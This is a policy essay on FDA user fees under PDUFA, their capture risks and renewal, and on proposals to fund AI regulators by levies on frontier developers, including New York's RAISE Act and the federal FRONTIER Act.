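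Kanter and Carpenter (2023), in *The Revolving Door in Health Care Regulation*, studied political appointees across the US health department from 2004 to 2020 and found that 15% had come directly from industry and 32% left for it. These figures show that such moves are common, but not that they affect decisions. The most direct evidence of an effect would be that reviewers who later took industry jobs had been more lenient before they left. The figures also cover officials in many agencies that aren't funded by user fees, and few of these officials would have reviewed drugs. Ending the fees would not make better-paid industry jobs less attractive.

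### The case for the fees

Defenders reply that no company buys an approval. The law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* says the program "does not presuppose any regulatory outcome". The fees are also small compared with what is at stake. ASPE estimates that they made up between 0.5% and 2.0% of the cost of developing a new drug, vaccine or complex device. Companies would care just as much about the decision if taxpayers paid for the review. These points answer the suspicion of bribery well, but they don't address the companies' collective influence over the terms.

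Another reply is that appropriations are unreliable. Without fees, the FDA's drug reviews would depend on annual budget fights, and the delays of the 1980s might return. Califf said in 2022, "I wish the taxpayer paid for all the FDA", but he thought the fees brought discipline to reviews. The near-lapse that year weakens the argument somewhat. Congress has to renew the fees too, though only every five years, and the FDA can't collect them unless appropriations stay above the legal floor.

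Carpenter, whose studies supplied much of the case against the deadlines, has also warned against seeing capture too readily. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), he models a regulator that learns about a product while it waits and that responds to political pressure, including pressure from patients. Such a regulator may approve the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones, because patients with no treatment have the most to gain. The companies that make the first drugs then appear to be protected from competitors, even though the regulator never set out to help them. The model shows that a pattern of favorable treatment is not enough to establish capture without knowing why the regulator acted as it did, though it doesn't prove that the FDA is free of capture.

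### The dispute since 2025

By 2025, the two parties had partly switched their Reagan-era positions on user fees. A commission led by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. attacked the fees in its "Make America Healthy Again" report. At a conference covered in Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape*, deputy FDA commissioner Grace Graham repeated Kennedy's criticism and called for reform to protect public trust. Democratic congressman Jake Auchincloss defended the fees as effective.

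Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, suggested in 2025 that the fees could be lower, RAPS reported. Lower fees would make the agency less dependent on companies but leave it with less to spend unless Congress replaced the money. FDA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Summary* instead proposed cutting appropriations by 11.4% and raising fees by 4.0%, which would have raised the industry's share of the whole agency's budget from about 49% to 53%. Congress rejected the deeper cuts, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

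Researchers at Yale have proposed keeping the fee system but reforming it. Members of a Yale group that studies drug regulation attended the FDA's consultation on April 20, 2026, where staff presented the nearly finished deal. Minutes from the FDA (2026) record complaints that the deal included no measure of whether the fees were bringing patients safer drugs sooner. Several participants objected that the FDA and companies would meet twice a year about Sentinel, the agency's system for monitoring marketed drugs, without independent researchers present. Adding measures of patients' health would be a modest but important change, because the existing goals mostly reward the FDA for being on time.

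Industry fees did not protect the FDA from layoffs in spring 2025, when the health department cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. Reviews mostly stayed on schedule. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that the drug companies' negotiators asked in February 2026 why payroll spending from the fees had risen in a year of staff cuts.

Budget cuts can also cause trouble because the FDA may have to take money from its other work to meet the conditions meant to keep public money in drug review. According to agency sources in Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026*, a 2025 House bill would have met the legal floor for total appropriations, but the FDA might still have had to cut programs not funded by fees to keep its public spending on drug review high enough.

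### PDUFA VIII

In August 2026, the FDA published its proposed commitment letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The main review deadlines stay as they were in PDUFA VII, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. Hobbs (2026), in the trade column *Watchdog Wednesday*, called it the first such deal in thirty years to be shorter, cost less and involve less hiring than the one before.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes many changes that companies should welcome. The FDA would give priority to questions about the trials on which an application will mainly rely. It would meet with companies to discuss their factories before they apply, and again after an inspection that finds problems. If those problems threatened approval, the agency could extend its deadline once, by three months. An outside assessor would look for ways to reduce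 avoidable rejections and missed deadlines.

Two of the changes are relevant to the safety dispute. The three-month extension applies to problems with factories, not to doubts about a drug's risks. The FDA would also comment on a drug's label one to two months before the deadline, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that rushed labels were one way the deadlines caused harm, so earlier comments could help, or they could just make the rush happen earlier.

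The proposed fee changes, which need legislation, came partly from the government's agenda. A company would pay half the application fee, saving $2.3 million at the fiscal 2027 rate, if its data included at least one early-stage trial in the United States begun after October 1, 2027. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. The FDA brought both ideas to the negotiations, according to its list of sessions. Because the law sets the total the fees must raise, a discount for some companies would probably raise rates for others. In this case the companies were responding to the administration's industrial policy, which is evidence against the idea that they dictate the terms.

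A renewal looks likely, though its final contents are uncertain. BIO supports the agreement and wants Congress to pass it by the deadline. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and the Congress that meets in January will write the bill. Hobbs expects Democrats to defend the FDA's normal procedures more firmly, while companies worry about hearings and laws on drug prices. In RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a senior FDA official said the election was unlikely to affect the renewal. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* presents the effect as less certain, and notes that the result might also complicate the confirmation of Overton, President Trump's choice for commissioner.

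The bill could also carry other reforms. In February 2026, Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chaired the Senate health committee, released a plan for modernizing the FDA. Brossi, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*, treat the plan as a sign of what Congress might attach. Democrats will now decide which reforms to include, but they still need President Trump's signature before the fees expire in September.

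## Proposals to fund AI regulators the same way, up to December 2026

People were calling for an "FDA for AI" well before anyone had worked out how to fund one. Most versions concern approval regulation, in which a company may not sell or deploy a product until a regulator has judged it acceptable. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale. A few writers then discussed fees, and New York has since passed a law that charges AI developers for the state's oversight of them.

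### Fees in the early proposals

*Certified Safe* (2024) comes closest to proposing PDUFA for AI. Its scheme for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is based mainly on how the US certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, it would agree on a list of safety requirements with the regulator, and afterwards it would run experiments to show that the model met each one.

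*Certified Safe* suggests "a similar program" to the FDA's user fees for AI, with care to avoid regulatory capture. Those fees provided $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion in the FDA's 2024 budget for the safety of medical products. The AI regulator would need much less money, since the FDA's medical work covers around 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities. Fees might also pay for automated tests or subsidize small developers. The paper spends only a few sentences on the suggestion and doesn't specify a fee rate, review deadlines or who would negotiate the terms.

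Eight months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had recommended fees as a way to protect a regulator's independence, though the usual complaint is that fees weaken it. *Safe before sale* (2023) called for "mandatory industry fees" and a budget large enough for the regulator to hire outside evaluators itself. The evaluators would then presumably answer to the regulator instead of the developer whose model they were testing. For scale, the institute cited Britain's aviation regulator, with revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator, with about £90 million and 700 staff. AI developers above some threshold might pay part of the cost. But the paper expressly leaves out the political economy of the FDA, so it doesn't test the recommendation against PDUFA's history.

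The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is the most critical of these texts, though it takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It accepts that fees give the FDA enough money for its reviews, but objects that the agency has to account to the companies for how it spends the money, which gives them leverage.

AI Now gets some of the details wrong. It cites an estimate that fees fund 65% of the FDA's work, which is about right for the human drugs program, but fees fund only about half of the whole agency's work. It also describes reviewers as supported by a particular applicant's fees and reporting back to that applicant, but the FDA pools the fees. AI Now's argument depends only on the agency answering to the industry collectively, which it does when the fee program comes up for renewal.

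Carpenter, the critic of the FDA's deadlines, co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell in 2024. The passages quoted from it in *Certified Safe* are about approval, not fees. In one, Carpenter and Ezell caution that approval regulation works in a "world of large samples and well-defined risks" that AI doesn't resemble.

### New York's levy

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's Department of Financial Services will divide "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act in "pro rata shares" among "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run, and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that hasn't paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Governor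 Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

This is a levy, because developers owe it without applying for anything and get no decision in return. A new office in the department will review reports of safety incidents, receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and publish a yearly report from 2028, but it won't approve models. Nearly all the deadlines in the act apply to developers, who have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, for example. The charge has no expiry date, and the developers who pay it have no formal role in setting the total. The attorney general, who is outside the department, sues for the largest penalties, so the staff funded by the levy don't control the most serious enforcement.

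The act doesn't specify what the developers' shares are proportional to. The office could charge every developer the same amount or base the shares on revenue or computing power, and it can settle this by regulation. The act also sets no ceiling on the total and doesn't require the state to contribute tax money. Under PDUFA, the industry's share of drug review funding took about 30 years to reach around three-quarters, whereas New York's developers could pay the whole cost from the first year.

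The charge was a late addition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither the earlier versions of the bill nor California's law, which Hochul had used as her model, included it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California had changed that law significantly at the urging of AI developers. New York's legislators then bargained for some stronger terms.

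### Federal bills

The first federal plan of 2026 would have used tax money. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give legal standing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already works with leading developers on a voluntary basis. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a law firm's summary, puts the center's funding at $100 million a year.

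Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that developers' audit and transparency duties under the draft would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Congress would face the kind of recurring renewal that gives drug companies leverage, though without a fee. Unlike drug companies, AI developers could gain from a lapse, because it would end their audits. But they would have one reason to want a renewal, since a freeze on the states' broadest powers to regulate AI would end at the same time.

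In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does include a fee. Large developers would have to register each year and pay enough to cover the cost of registration. The fee would probably be small, because registering requires little more than filing names, addresses and a list of major owners.

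Much more money would go from developers to private inspectors. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. Because each developer would choose which organization to hire, these inspectors would depend on developers more directly than the FDA depends on drug companies under PDUFA. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's standards can't take its application to a competing agency.

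The bill has several safeguards against this. The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke a verifier's license, for instance if models it had verified proved to be inadequately protected. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute's design would address the problem more simply, by having the regulator collect the money and hire the evaluators.

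| Proposal or law | Who pays | How the sum is set | Who controls the money | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Partly developers above a threshold | No formula; budget on the scale of aviation or nuclear regulators | The regulator | None given |
| *Certified Safe* | Developers | Not specified | Not specified | None given |
| RAISE Act | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Full cost of oversight, divided pro rata | Department of Financial Services | No review deadlines or expiry date |
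| Great American AI Act draft | Taxpayers | By Congress, $100 million a year | Commerce Department center | Audit duties expire after three years |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | Large developers | Cost of registration | Commerce Department | Yearly renewal |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Very large developers | By agreement with the verifier | The verifier | A report at least every six months |

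The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. If courts applied this to the RAISE Act, New York would have little oversight left to charge for. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

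### No approval to speed up

Drug companies pay the FDA for a decision they need before they can sell a drug. AI Now points out that AI companies need no such decision. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act require developers to file documents and pay, but not to wait for a decision on their models. Regulators therefore can't offer the 1992 bargain of faster decisions for more money, and developers have less reason to support a fee than drug companies did.

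Approval regulation would make AI developers care a great deal about how long testing takes. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, have proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Certified Safe* notes that no AI company's lead lasts more than a year, so the pressure for short deadlines could be stronger than it ever was for drugs.

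A deadline can put pressure on a regulator even if no fee depends on it, and what happens when the regulator misses it may matter as much for safety as how long the regulator has. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the first order would last 45 days at most. By then, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, and could not repeat the first order on the same facts. A secretary who missed the deadline would have to let the model back into use, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, even if the agency misses its goal date.

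It would also be hard to tell whether a deadline was doing harm, because AI has no settled equivalent of the withdrawals and black-box warnings that researchers counted for drugs. In New York, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would count either event even without death or injury.

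Even with an agreed definition, there would be few cases to study. Small numbers already weakened the drug studies. There are far fewer frontier models than new drugs, and newer models quickly replace existing ones. New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, so outside researchers couldn't match incidents to particular models, let alone to how thoroughly anyone had checked those models.

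### If five companies paid for the regulator

Suppose five developers equally split a regulator's annual budget of $100 million, the amount in the Great American AI Act draft. Each would pay $20 million, or 20% of the budget. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. A $20 million fee would be about 0.03% of that annual figure. Anthropic could easily afford the fee, but the regulator would depend heavily on each company that paid it.

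The FDA is unlikely to depend this much on any one company. A $4.6 million application fee is about 0.3% of the $1.36 billion in fees that the agency spent on drug review in fiscal 2025. A company would have to file about 59 applications in a year to supply a fifth of that sum, or somewhat fewer if it also paid yearly fees on approved products.

The importance of each developer's 20% share depends on the fee formula. If five developers each owed a fixed $20 million, the regulator would lose a fifth of its budget when one left the market. New York's law instead divides the full cost among the remaining developers, so the other four would pay $25 million each and the regulator would lose nothing. This removes most of the financial threat from any single company. The companies could still act together, though, and five can coordinate a lobbying campaign much more easily than a large industry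 can.

If regulators had to approve new models before release, developers might gladly pay higher fees in exchange for review deadlines, as drug companies did. Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year is about $5.7 billion a month. If delaying a new model by a month cost it just 1% of that month's revenue, it would lose $57 million, nearly three times its fee.

Five is only an assumption. New York's office must publish a list of the large developers that register, so the number there should become clear in 2027. *Certified Safe* expects few firms at the frontier, because training a single model might cost $1 billion by 2027. But it also cites a projection that achieving the abilities of a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost only $1 million by 2028. A threshold based on computing power alone might eventually cover many more companies, or miss capable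 models trained with less computing power. New York's revenue test should keep the number of payers small in either case.

### Capture without fees

People who write about AI and worry about regulatory capture mostly focus on causes other than fees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who lack expertise then turn to the companies for it. A 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), examined AI companies' influence over policy as a form of regulatory capture. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, told The Guardian in April 2026 that OpenAI sounded as if it wanted more oversight but had successfully lobbied for an administration opposed to it.

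The changes to California's law are a more concrete example. Developers obtained them without paying any regulator's salaries, which weakens the claim that an industry's influence comes from fees. Fees could still do harm, because companies that already have lawmakers' attention would also be funding the agency.

AI Now identifies a conflict of interest with no close parallel at the FDA: an AI regulator might collect money from companies and use some of it to rent their computers. Testing AI models takes a lot of computing power, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI products. Publicly owned computers would help with this, but funding the regulator from general taxation would not.

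*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to any central regulator, however it is funded. Many groups besides AI companies would lobby such an agency. Licensed professionals, for instance, might press for a rule requiring one of them to review any AI output that competes with their work. This seems a fair objection to giving one agency very broad powers, but it applies much less to an office like New York's, which handles disclosures about catastrophic risk.

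### Small developers

The opposite worry is that fees and rules protect the largest companies from competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favors large drug companies, and suggests lighter requirements for AI developers with fewer users. For most small developers, the cost of testing would probably matter more than the regulator's fee.

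The fee could still be unfair if the state divided it badly. A $20 million share would be 4% of revenue for a company that has just passed New York's $500 million revenue threshold, more than 100 times the percentage Anthropic would pay. Basing shares on revenue would fix this, but the regulator would then depend even more on the companies that pay the most.

Exempting small companies altogether also has a drawback, because a new company with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model and owe New York nothing. It would still have to report safety incidents, but larger competitors would pay for the office that reviewed its reports. The FRONTIER Act would reach more of these companies, because its registration fee applies to those with at least $50 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in AI spending.

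### Designing around PDUFA's weak points

The simplest protection is to set the levy's formula by statute and leave the payers out of the negotiations. New York has done most of this, but it left "pro rata shares" undefined, so developers can lobby the office over what the term means. A full-cost levy also gives the office little reason to limit its spending, and the companies could fairly complain if costs grew without limit. The legislature could approve the total each year and have the office divide it among the companies by a fixed formula.

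Leaving out an expiry date would reduce the payers' leverage. On Olson's account, it might also slow the FDA's reviews, but an AI office that doesn't approve models would have no reviews to delay. If Congress adopted approval regulation, it could set deadlines, but the agency's income shouldn't depend on meeting them, and a model shouldn't be cleared for release automatically when the agency misses one.

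Funding the regulator from general taxes would end its financial dependence on developers, but would subject it to yearly budget fights. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft is only an authorization, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A legislature could also pay the levy into its general treasury and fund the regulator separately. Developers would then bear the cost without the agency's budget depending on what they paid, but lawmakers could spend the levy on something else.
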